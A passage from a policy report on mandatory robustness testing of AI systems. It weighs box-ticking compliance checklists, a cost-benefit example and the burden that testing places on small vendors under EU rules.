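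If authorities ask only for documents, vendors may get good at writing them. The Fraunhofer FOKUS checklist includes a yes-or-no question about whether robustness test reports exist, so it shares this weakness with many buyers' questionnaires.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the travel technology company Amadeus, shows what such questions can miss. The study covered 41 compliance questionnaire items about nine AI systems. Two experts identified 37 gaps, and seven of the nine systems had gaps in more than one area. The researchers point out that systems with similar answers can have different problems. For example, one company may have no metrics, while another measures everything but has never decided what result would be unacceptable. An inspector with a checklist would have trouble telling the two companies apart. Nine systems are too few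 to show how common this is.

Box-ticking can happen under stricter rules too. The American retailer Target was certified as compliant with the payment-card standard in September 2013, but thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it later that year. The certificate described the company only as it was on the day of the assessment.

### Whether the cost is justified

The main argument for mandatory testing is the money it saves people outside the company. In the worked example, a required test costs the company $28,500 on average but saves other people $126,000. Companies often object that mandatory testing is expensive, which is true for some products.

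The result depends on the 30% chance of a serious flaw. If only one product in 20 had such a flaw, and nothing else changed, each required test would cost society about $34,000 more than it saved. Required testing breaks even when a little over 11% of products have such a flaw. A law that covered every chatbot and note-taking tool could therefore easily do more harm than good, even if each test were excellent. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses avoids much of this waste but leaves out some dangerous agents.

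A required test costs small vendors more per sale because they make fewer sales. If some of them leave the market, customers have fewer products to choose from, and large vendors may feel less pressure to improve their own.

The European Union now lets all small and medium-sized vendors use a simplified quality management system that was previously available only to the very smallest. This reduces paperwork without removing the duty to test. Exempting small vendors from testing would be harder to defend, since a company with five employees can sell CV software that screens a million applicants. Under the payment-card rules, the work required depends partly on how a company handles card data, so a small shop that keeps card numbers on its own computers has more to prove than one that never receives them.
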